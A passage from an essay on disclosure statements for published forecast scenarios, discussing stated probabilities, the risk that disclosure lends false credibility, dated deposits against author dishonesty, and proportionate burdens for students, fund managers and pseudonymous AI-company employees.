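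Novelists don't open by stating how likely their plot is, and a disclosure statement that does this will weaken a story somewhat. But it doesn't have to give away the details of the endings. Authors also sometimes interrupt their own stories. Near the end, Citrini stops pretending that it is 2028 and reminds readers that it is still February 2026, which is one of the most effective moments in the essay.

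A more serious version of this complaint is that an honest "3 in 100" may persuade fewer people than no number at all. Many people expect experts to give definite answers, and Ascher notes that forecasters are tempted to hide their uncertainty to avoid losing credibility. Politicians who favour the status quo can also use any admission of doubt as an excuse to do nothing. Printing the likelihood of the outcome beside the "3 in 100" should help, since a 12 per cent chance of a week without electricity is alarming enough. If a scenario still loses its force once readers know how likely it is, it depended on them overestimating the danger.

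A well-presented statement can also make a bad scenario look trustworthy. In experiments, advisers who disclosed a conflict sometimes exaggerated more, and an author who has completed all nine items may also feel freer to exaggerate. Friedman thinks *Plan A*'s admissions make it more honest, but argues that authors who want to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political transformation it depends on. Whether or not he is right about the plan, disclosing an assumption doesn't make it more plausible. For this reason, nobody should treat the list as a mark of quality or a score out of nine.

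Authors can also lie, for example by claiming that they wrote the forecast before they chose a policy, and readers would have no way to check. Depositing a dated copy of the first estimates with a library or a journal would make this lie much harder to tell and would take almost no effort.

A disclosure statement is also a greater burden for a student writing a blog post over a weekend than for the *Plan A* team, which had a year and the staff to write supplements. The *Aqua Book*, the British government's guide to producing analysis, recommends checks in proportion to what depends on the result, which addresses a similar problem. If disclosure worked the same way, the student could write "no model, no reviewers, no funding" and finish the statement in an hour. A fund manager whose essay could move share prices should have to list every relevant position and promise not to close any for a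 set period after publication.

Disclosure may be riskier for individual authors than for large organisations. An employee of an AI company who publishes a worrying scenario under a pseudonym could lose their job by naming their employer. They could instead write "One author works at a leading AI company and owns shares in it", which would give readers most of what they need. Newspapers and grant-makers could encourage disclosure by asking for a statement before they cover or fund a scenario, but they would have to accept short statements so that authors without compliance staff could comply.
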